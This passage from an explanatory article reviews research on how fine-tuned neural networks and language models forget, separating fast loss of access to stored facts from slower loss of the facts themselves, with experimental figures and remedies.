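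This erosion can do lasting damage even without a collapse. In one experiment, the team removed the shared part of every weight change during training, and recall of A never collapsed. But after 5,000 steps the network recalled only 45% of A, compared with 51% when the collapse had occurred and ended.

Replay had a similarly limited benefit. The team replayed 16 of the 128 facts in A and tested the others. At the low point, replay raised recall of these unpracticed facts from 17% to 50%, much as relearning a few associations had helped the rest in Hinton and Plaut's network. But by the end, recall was only 62% with replay, compared with 54% without.

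The smallest network also allows an estimate of how much of the forgetting was a loss of access. After about 1,000 steps it recalled 55% of A. Removing the part of the first layer's change that acted on the shared part of the keys raised this to 91%. Of the 45 percentage points the network had lost, 36 were therefore a loss of access. At most, the other 9 were a loss of storage, since another change to the network might have recovered more.

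### Removing one direction from a real language model

Palit and colleagues then tested OLMo 2 1B, a language model with about a billion weights, trained on ordinary text. They tracked 422 facts, such as who manufactures a product or where a company is headquartered. They fine-tuned the model on new facts whose answers began differently from any of the old answers.

Some of the new facts were about 250 invented people, each with a randomly chosen employer, birthplace, citizenship and language. The others were about real products whose manufacturers the model had not learned. A product's name often gives a clue to its manufacturer, since a car probably comes from a carmaker, but an invented person's name gives no clue to their employer.

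In the first 25 to 30 training steps, recall of the old facts rose from 87% to about 93%. All of the newly correct answers had already ranked first among the possible answers, but the model had assigned a higher probability to words that were not answers. Training on the new documents made the model more likely to give an answer, which improved access to the old facts without retraining it on them.

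Recall then collapsed. It later recovered somewhat for invented people but kept falling for real products. Palit and colleagues attribute the difference to whether the new answers were predictable. For products, the shared direction keeps helping the model choose a suitable manufacturer, so training does not push the model to undo the shift.

To undo the shift directly, the team compared every weight matrix in the model's main layers with its value before fine-tuning. Mathematically, one can split the difference between two matrices into a series of simple patterns, each with its own direction, and the largest should carry most of what the new facts have in common. The team subtracted only this pattern from each matrix:

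*edited weights = current weights − largest pattern in the change*.

For comparison, they subtracted a random pattern of the same size. They made the edits on copies, so training itself continued as before.

| New facts | Training step | Old facts recalled without editing | Old facts after removing the largest pattern | Old facts after removing a random pattern | New facts before and after removing the largest pattern |
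|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28% | 77% | 28% | 3%, 1% |
| Invented people | 400 | 38% | 70% | 38% | 90%, 40% |
| Real products | 80 | 73% | 88% | 73% | 46%, 25% |
| Real products | 400 | 55% | 79% | 55% | 100%, 66% |

The edit also made the model worse at recalling the new facts, so it may have only returned the model to an earlier point in its training. To check, the team compared edited and unedited models that recalled the same share of the new product facts. When both recalled 34% of them, the edited model recalled 88% of the old facts and the unedited one 73%.

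A weakness of this test is that the edit uses the original weights, which still hold all the old facts. Subtracting the whole change would bring them all back. One pattern per matrix is only about 15% of the change by squared size and is unlikely to contain hundreds of separate answers, but it could, so the result is less conclusive than the recovery with invented people. That recovery used only the new data, although it was modest, from 28% at step 80 to 38% at step 400.

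Palit and colleagues describe their smallest network as deliberately extreme and expect recovery through normalization to be weaker with real data. They studied only one model trained on ordinary text, and the invented people and real products differed in more than predictability. The collapse may be common even if spontaneous recovery is uncommon.

### A resemblance to suppressed word lists

Postman, Stark and Fraser proposed in 1968 that people learning a second word list suppress the first list's answers as a set. The common shift is a similar idea, and Palit and colleagues cite the 1968 experiment. In both accounts, new learning favors one set of answers over another without erasing the links between particular cues and answers, so the old answers can return.

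Most of A's right answers still ranked first when Palit and colleagues considered only the answers in A's half. Similarly, people can recognize some words that they can't recall.

People, however, recover some of the old answers after a rest, whereas a network needs more training. The network loses access to A's answers because training makes it more likely to give other answers, and it keeps access to B's because they are among those other answers. It does not need to suppress A's answers to learn B'. The resemblance makes suppression of a whole set more plausible as a mechanism, but it is not evidence that people's brains work this way.

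### Two timescales of forgetting

In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models* (November 2026), Luo, Lee and colleagues reported a similar separation between fast loss of access and slow loss of storage. They trained small transformers on an artificial grammar. Each sequence starts as one symbol, and the grammar rewrites every symbol as a pair at each of four levels, producing 16 symbols. In the main experiment, every symbol had six interchangeable rewritings, much as a writer can choose between "sofa" and "couch".

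After the networks had learned the grammar, Luo and colleagues fine-tuned them on sequences that used only three of the six rewritings. The networks had nothing new to learn and only had to stop using the other three.

They stopped quickly. At each level, the share of discarded rewritings in their output fell from about half to nearly zero, starting at the level closest to the finished sequence. The time this took was roughly proportional to

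*m^(ℓ/2)*,

where *m* is the number of rewritings kept and *ℓ* is the level, counted from the finished sequence upward. With three kept, the top level should take 3² / 3^0.5, or about five times, as long as the bottom one. Luo and colleagues can derive this from the size of the first correction, but they do not have a full explanation of why it holds for the higher levels.

For a long time after the networks stopped using some rewritings, they could still interpret them, as a person who has stopped writing "sofa" can still read it. When the team replaced a kept rewriting in the input with a discarded one of the same meaning, the network's representation hardly changed. The network began to treat the two as different only after orders of magnitude more training.

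Linear probes gave the same result. Training can teach a probe what the network has lost, but Luo and colleagues trained their probes only on kept rewritings and tested them on discarded ones. A probe could succeed only if the network still represented both kinds in the same way.

The slow loss seems to come from random variation between training examples. The training method changes a weight by roughly the learning rate *η* at each step. If all the steps go the same way, the total change after *t* steps is about *η* × *t*. If the direction varies at random, many steps cancel out, and the total is about *η* × √*t*. The number of steps needed for a given change is therefore proportional to 1/*η* in the first case and 1/*η*² in the second.

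Reducing the learning rate tenfold should therefore make the output take 10 times as long to change and the representations 100 times as long. Luo and colleagues tested three learning rates across a tenfold range, and the results matched both predictions. They also changed the training so that it stopped lowering the probability of rewritings that were already very unlikely. The representations deteriorated just as before, so continued suppression was not the cause.

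### When relearning stops being quick

The same researchers measured savings by training the fine-tuned networks on the full grammar again. When this retraining began soon after the networks had stopped using the discarded rewritings, they relearned those at the upper three levels faster than a new network learned them. When it began after a very long period of fine-tuning, only the top level still showed savings.

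These measurements, which came from a single run, also show that a lack of savings does not prove that a trace is gone. Relearning began to take longer while the probes could still decode the discarded rewritings almost perfectly. At the bottom level, relearning always took longer than learning from scratch, because the network first had to undo its strong bias toward the other rewritings.

Luo and colleagues trained a model with about 34 million weights on documents that mixed English and French sentences, then fine-tuned it on English alone. Well before step 100, it stopped writing French. If retraining on both languages began by about step 100, the model's French returned almost immediately. After 1,000 or more steps of English, the model took nearly as long to relearn French as a model that had learned only English took to learn it for the first time.

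English probably helps a model learn French, so the team used a model that knew English but had never seen French as a comparison. This let them tell what the original training in French had contributed, and after enough further training very little of that contribution was left. Another test supported this finding, as French context eventually gave the model almost no help in predicting an English sentence. The pattern was similar for English and Turkish. When the team fine-tuned larger models to use a particular style of computer code, they saw the pattern only in some cases.

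Both studies from late 2026 found that networks first lose access to stored information and later gradually lose the information itself. Palit's networks regained access to A while learning something else, but Luo's did not resume using the discarded rewritings because their training data continued to discourage it. Palit and colleagues attribute the gradual loss to small overlaps between new and old facts, while Luo and colleagues attribute it to accumulated noise. Both processes could occur in the same model.

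### When a model has no room left

Some loss of stored information may be unavoidable. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) argue that a model's capacity determines the minimum it must forget to learn something new. They cite estimates that a language model can store 2 to 4 bits of information per weight, so a model with 6 million weights could hold about 1.5 to 3 megabytes.

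They trained one model of this size on English and Spanish text until it had seen 17,000 tokens per weight, about 100 billion in all, and another on only 20 tokens per weight. They then fine-tuned both on Spanish. To protect what the models already knew, they added a second term to the error that training tries to reduce:

*total error = error on Spanish + λ × change in predictions on earlier kinds of text*.

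A larger *λ* gives more protection. The text for the second term came from the models themselves, which had written it before the fine-tuning. (Robins had used a network's own outputs in a similar way in 1995.)

The model with less training improved at Spanish without getting worse at English. The heavily trained model got worse at English whenever it improved at Spanish, and with a large *λ*, heavily trained models could not reach the Spanish target even after 100 passes through the data.

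This is evidence of storage loss because the protection should prevent most losses of access. If the model still held its knowledge of English and only failed to use it, the second term would keep correcting the failure. The remaining trade-off is what one would expect if new knowledge had to replace old knowledge. But the models might also have had enough room, and training might have failed to find weights that worked for both languages. Marek and colleagues inferred how full a model was from its size and training, rather than measuring the stored information directly. Most of their models had no more than 46 million weights.

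Protection worked well when the models had spare capacity. In a model with 205 million weights, it nearly eliminated the damage that training on mathematics did to predictions of general text, and text the model had generated protected against this damage as well as the original data did. Protection also worked when a chatbot with about a billion weights learned a language for designing computer chips. Limited capacity is therefore a poor explanation for most of the forgetting in these models, since they could learn the new material and keep the old.

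Without protection, a lower learning rate reduced forgetting but required more steps. The noise that Luo and colleagues describe could explain part of the reduction. At a tenth of the learning rate, a model takes about ten times as many steps to learn the same material, and its random changes add up to 1/10 × √10, or about a third, of what they would otherwise have been.

### Forgetting in widely used models

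Developers of widely used models fine-tune them on large, varied datasets, so forgetting may be less severe in those models than in these experiments. Harmon and colleagues compared almost 30 models with their earlier versions on 12 public tests. Most such comparisons use average scores, which can hide forgetting. If a model forgets one president's name and learns another's, its average score stays the same.

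Harmon and colleagues therefore counted the questions that a model answered correctly before further training and incorrectly after it. On multiple-choice tests some of these changes are luck, so they subtracted the share expected from guessing:

*forgetting from luck = (1 − a) / (k − 1) × (1 − b)*,

where *a* is the accuracy before, *b* is the accuracy after and *k* is the number of options. Suppose a model scores 70% both times on questions with four options, but 15% of its answers have changed from right to wrong and 15% from wrong to right. Lucky guesses account for 0.3/3 × 0.3, or 3%, so the corrected figure for forgetting is 12%, although the average did not change at all.

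Forgetting was mostly low to moderate. Training to follow instructions did the most harm to answers about culture and general knowledge, while many answers in mathematics changed from wrong to right. Larger models usually forgot less. Averaging a model's weights from before and after training, a remedy some researchers recommend, did not reliably help.

The figures measure behavior, and Harmon and colleagues point out that they may include cases where a model still has the knowledge but fails to use it. Some of the apparent forgetting was clearly of this kind. For example, when the answer options were numbers, some models trained on code gave the number instead of its letter, and others put their answers inside a program. The gains may likewise reflect new learning, or training to follow instructions may have helped a model use mathematics it already knew.

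In *HyperRepair*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to restore a fine-tuned model's general abilities without changing its weights. They added a small network, about 0.13% of the model's size, that adjusts the representation just before the readout and is meant to stay inactive on the specialized task. In their main test, this raised the general scores of all six fine-tuned models, to an average of 93.4% of the original models' scores, and almost fully preserved the specialized skills. Such a small network could not easily replace a large body of lost knowledge, so much of what it restored was probably still in the model. But the team used correctly answered general questions to develop the added networks, so the networks may have contributed some skills of their own.
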